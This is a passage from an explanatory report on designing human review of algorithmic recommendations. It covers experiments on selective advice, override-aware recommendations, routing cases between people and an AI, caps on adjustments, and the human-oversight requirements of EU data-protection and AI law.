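Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, also had people judge first, but did not always show them a recommendation afterward. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. A second model then used the case, the participant's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to determine whether the participant would see the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained this model on 6,250 earlier predictions to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person.

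One experiment randomly assigned 1,096 online workers to five groups, and each worker assessed 50 defendants. The outcome was coded as 1 if the defendant violated the terms and 0 otherwise, so estimating a 30 percent chance of violation for a defendant who did not violate them gives a squared error of 0.09.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average squared error | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
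| Never | 0.281 | – |
| At random times | 0.245 | 68% |
| Always | 0.230 | 31% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.219 | 74% |
| Only when it was closer to the actual outcome | 0.175 | 72% |

The last row is an upper limit, because no real system has the outcome in advance. The second model's decision to show or withhold advice was correct 74 percent of the time.

People accepted advice more than twice as often when they did not get it every time, even when it appeared at random. Some of the benefit may come from showing advice less often, and it might fade as people get used to the system. Selective advice also led people to miss more of the defendants who violated their terms (51 percent, compared with 42 percent when they always saw advice) but to wrongly flag fewer of the others (23 percent, compared with 38 percent).

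The improvement was modest compared with a simple baseline. In the records from which the cases came, 29.8 percent of defendants violated their terms. If the test cases were similar, predicting 30 percent for every defendant would have produced an average squared error of about 0.21, slightly lower than that of people with selective advice. The algorithm alone had an error of about 0.20.

People with selective advice had a lower average absolute error than the algorithm (0.38 against about 0.40), but overconfident estimates can do well on that measure. Answering "0 percent" for everyone would have given an error of about 0.30.

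### Recommendations that allow for overrides

A designer who knows which recommendations people will ignore can focus the algorithm on the rest. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this with an invented hiring task. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 applicants for roles in engineering, sales or communications. They knew each applicant's role, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants.

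An algorithm acting alone should recommend hiring applicants of any personality type in which at least half are good. Type E meets this threshold only because of its engineers, since fewer than half of its sales and communications applicants are good.

McLaughlin and Spiess expected people to hire engineers whatever the recommendation, so they built another version that ignored the engineers and recommended rejecting type E. Two other versions made no recommendation for types B and C, where the role could settle the decision.

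| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Departures from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best for an algorithm acting alone | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but none for types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, but none for types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The best possible algorithm would have been right 76 percent of the time by itself, and so would a person who made perfect use of the role alone. People who used the version that ignored engineers were right more often than either, even though accepting all its recommendations could not have produced better results than accepting all of the standard version's. These results come from the November 2026 version of the paper, which covers 1,083 participants.

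The task was favourable to overrides because participants could see a chart of every applicant's role, personality type and quality, and could be completely certain about engineers. Complete certainty is also the safe case for an override in Peng and colleagues' theorem. Few reviewers of systems that use many features have such clear private information, and few designers know in advance how that information relates to the algorithm's features.

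Even with the version in the last row, participants made the correct decision only 80 percent of the time, whereas a perfect reasoner would have done so 96 percent of the time. Relying on people to override a recommendation that is deliberately wrong for some cases is also risky. If reviewers grow tired and start to approve every recommendation, a company using this version would reject good engineers.

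### Sending each case to a person or a machine

An organisation can divide cases between a person and an algorithm instead of trying to improve how they work together on every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out how to do this for yes-or-no decisions. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the 2023 experiment with radiologists, and concluded from it that each case should usually go to either the radiologist or the algorithm alone.

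The method needs an AI system with calibrated probabilities. If the system gives a statement a probability x of being true, its more likely answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The designer also measures V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they see x. A case should go to the machine whenever max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x).

In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw probabilities from GPT-4o, which had no access to the internet, while the participants could search the web. These are the researchers' estimates for three ranges of probability:

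| AI's average probability that a statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if a person decides, seeing the AI's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The best policy let the AI decide when its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and sent the cases in between to people. The January 2026 version of the paper reports a second stage that tested this and other policies with new participants.

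| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases beat both the AI alone and people with AI help, and it cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. In the cases that went to people, showing them the AI's probability made no detectable difference. The best possible combination of people's answers and the AI's probabilities would have been right 75.3 percent of the time, so a better design could have gained little.

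People lost accuracy mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that people distrusted the AI, whereas the explanation given for the 2023 experiment was that people underweighted the AI's predictions.

When an algorithm is uncertain, it makes sense to call in a person only if that person can find out more. The fact-checkers could search the web, but the planners in Revilla and colleagues' study helped least with uncertain near-term forecasts.

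The algorithm's confidence is also a poor guide to which cases people should review when its data are faulty. In Allegheny County, screeners who saw only borderline scores would have missed many of the scores that were wrongly low. An organisation could guard against this by also having people review a random sample of the cases in which the algorithm is confident, though this would take some time.

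### Testing whether reviewers add anything

These designs can help only if reviewers have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues' swapping test can check for this, but it requires pairs of cases with identical features, and with 300 features almost no such pairs exist. Using similar cases instead is risky, because the expert may be responding to a remaining difference between them that the algorithm has already used.

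An organisation could instead pair cases that received the same recommendation. Suppose the algorithm recommends 60 for two students whose true percentiles are 70 and 55, and the reviewer changes the recommendations to 68 and 62. Swapping the reviewer's numbers would increase the errors from 2 and 7 to 8 and 13. The reviewer has therefore correctly ranked two students to whom the algorithm had given the same recommendation, even though raising the second student's number was a mistake.

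If reviewers had nothing to add, a swap would be as likely to help as to harm. If swaps did harm in 14 out of 20 pairs, that would be weak evidence that reviewers had extra information, since chance alone would produce at least that many about 6 percent of the time. The same proportion across a few hundred pairs would be convincing.

This version cannot show whether the extra information is private or comes from features that the algorithm used badly. It also works only when outcomes don't depend on the reviewer's decision, so it can't be used for bail decisions.

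If a test finds that reviewers have information the algorithm lacks, that is a reason to try collecting it in a form the algorithm can use. The emergency doctors' results showed that such a finding doesn't justify letting reviewers override freely. If a test with enough cases finds no extra information, there is reason to doubt whether reviewers can improve accuracy at all.

### Limiting the size of adjustments

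A cap on the size of adjustments is the simplest of these designs. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments with students suggest that it can prevent some of the harm from free adjustment without putting people off the algorithm. But it also blocks large corrections in the rare cases where they are badly needed.

Suppose unrestricted adjustment raises the average error by 0.6 percentiles, as in the Swiss experiment, and capping adjustments at 10 percentiles prevents that increase. Over 1,000 students, the cap prevents 600 percentiles of error. Now suppose a data fault makes some recommendations wrong by 60 percentiles, and reviewers would notice and fix every one if they could. With the cap, they can correct only 10 of the 60, which leaves an error of 50. Twelve such recommendations among the 1,000 would add 600 percentiles of error and cancel the cap's benefit.

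The student experiments contained no planted faults, so they measured the benefit of a cap but not its main drawback, which is that it can stop a reviewer from fully correcting a large error. For the apartment with three bathrooms, a reviewer with a limit of 10 percent could not have cut the model's estimate of $1,516,000 below about $1.36 million, still far more than similar apartments had sold for.

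Caps also restrict the wrong adjustments in some workplaces. At the British companies, planners' larger changes were more often in the right direction than their smaller ones, and a cap would have allowed all the small ones. A company could allow small changes and require a written reason or a colleague's agreement for large ones. None of the experiments above tested such a rule, and it might discourage the corrections that matter most.

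### What European Union law requires

Two EU laws limit how far an organisation can restrict or remove human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This could apply to a bank's refusal of a loan but would not apply to a forecast of shampoo sales.

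GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the safeguards may include a right to human intervention. An organisation that automates a decision under an exception may therefore still have to provide a person to review it.

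The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it is no longer written as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected to the change, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped the change. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has replaced Article 22 with new provisions (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

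The EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. Whoever supplies the system must design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

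- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to override its output
- stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

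### Whether reviewers can meet these demands

Understanding a system's "capacities and limitations" is a more realistic demand than understanding its formula. Nobody can follow how 300 features combine, but an estate agent can learn that a pricing system has no data on leaks and handles odd layouts badly. Feature transparency helps with this kind of understanding, and it reduced errors in the demand experiments. Recognising a malfunction is harder. The child-welfare screeners could recognise one because they had the original records. A reviewer who sees cases one at a time would not notice a gradual loss of accuracy across thousands of them, so the organisation has to look for it in the statistics.

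Reviewers also need time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. These were design workshops, so they provide evidence of how people experienced the task, not how many errors they caught.

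Article 14's only requirement on automation bias is that reviewers can remain aware of it. Reviewers can't tell from this awareness which recommendation is wrong, and those who respond by distrusting all of them will reject more good ones. The list also omits the opposite mistake of changing sound recommendations, which was the problem in the Swiss experiment and for most of the bail judges. Training that warned only about over-reliance could make that mistake more common.

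The power to override is the easiest requirement to meet, since it takes only a button, but the requirement may rule out some designs. A strict cap on overrides seems hard to reconcile with a right to disregard the output in any particular situation, unless a reviewer can exceed the cap in exceptional cases. A private information adjustment has the same difficulty if the computer makes the final decision. Asking for a judgement before showing the recommendation does not conflict with this right.

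Dividing cases between people and machines is more complicated. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. Under the GDPR, however, decisions that the machine makes alone would have to fall under one of the three exceptions if they have significant effects. They would still need an exception if a reviewer approved all of them, because the EDPS regards such decisions as effectively automated.

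### For and against keeping human review

Neither law makes accuracy the sole purpose of human review. Someone refused a loan or a job may reasonably want a person to hear their side and take responsibility for the decision. An organisation could decide that this is worth a small loss of accuracy, and the loss in the Swiss experiment was small. Review can also protect against software faults, which can produce thousands of wrong recommendations at once. A comparison made while the system works properly does not measure the value of having people who would notice such a fault.

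But human review works as insurance only if reviewers can catch the system's errors. To do that, they need original records, time and some visible sign of the fault, and many have none of these. Without them, the people affected get worse decisions and little protection. The harm can also be much greater than in the Swiss experiment, as it was with the bail judges. A reviewer's signature may even make a bad system look safer than it is and weaken the pressure to test it.

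These objections are strongest against a default in which someone reviews every case and can change anything. Where the law allows it, an alternative is to review cases only on request. A person who challenges a decision can point out an outdated record or a change in circumstances, which gives the reviewer private information about that case. The reviewer can also spend an hour on the case instead of 15 seconds.

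Review on request doesn't help people who don't know that an algorithm misjudged them, or who lack the time or confidence to complain. It also misses mistakes in people's favour, which they have little reason to appeal. A child at risk cannot be expected to challenge a low score. For decisions like that, there is still a strong case for having someone review the recommendation before it takes effect, provided they can see more than the score.
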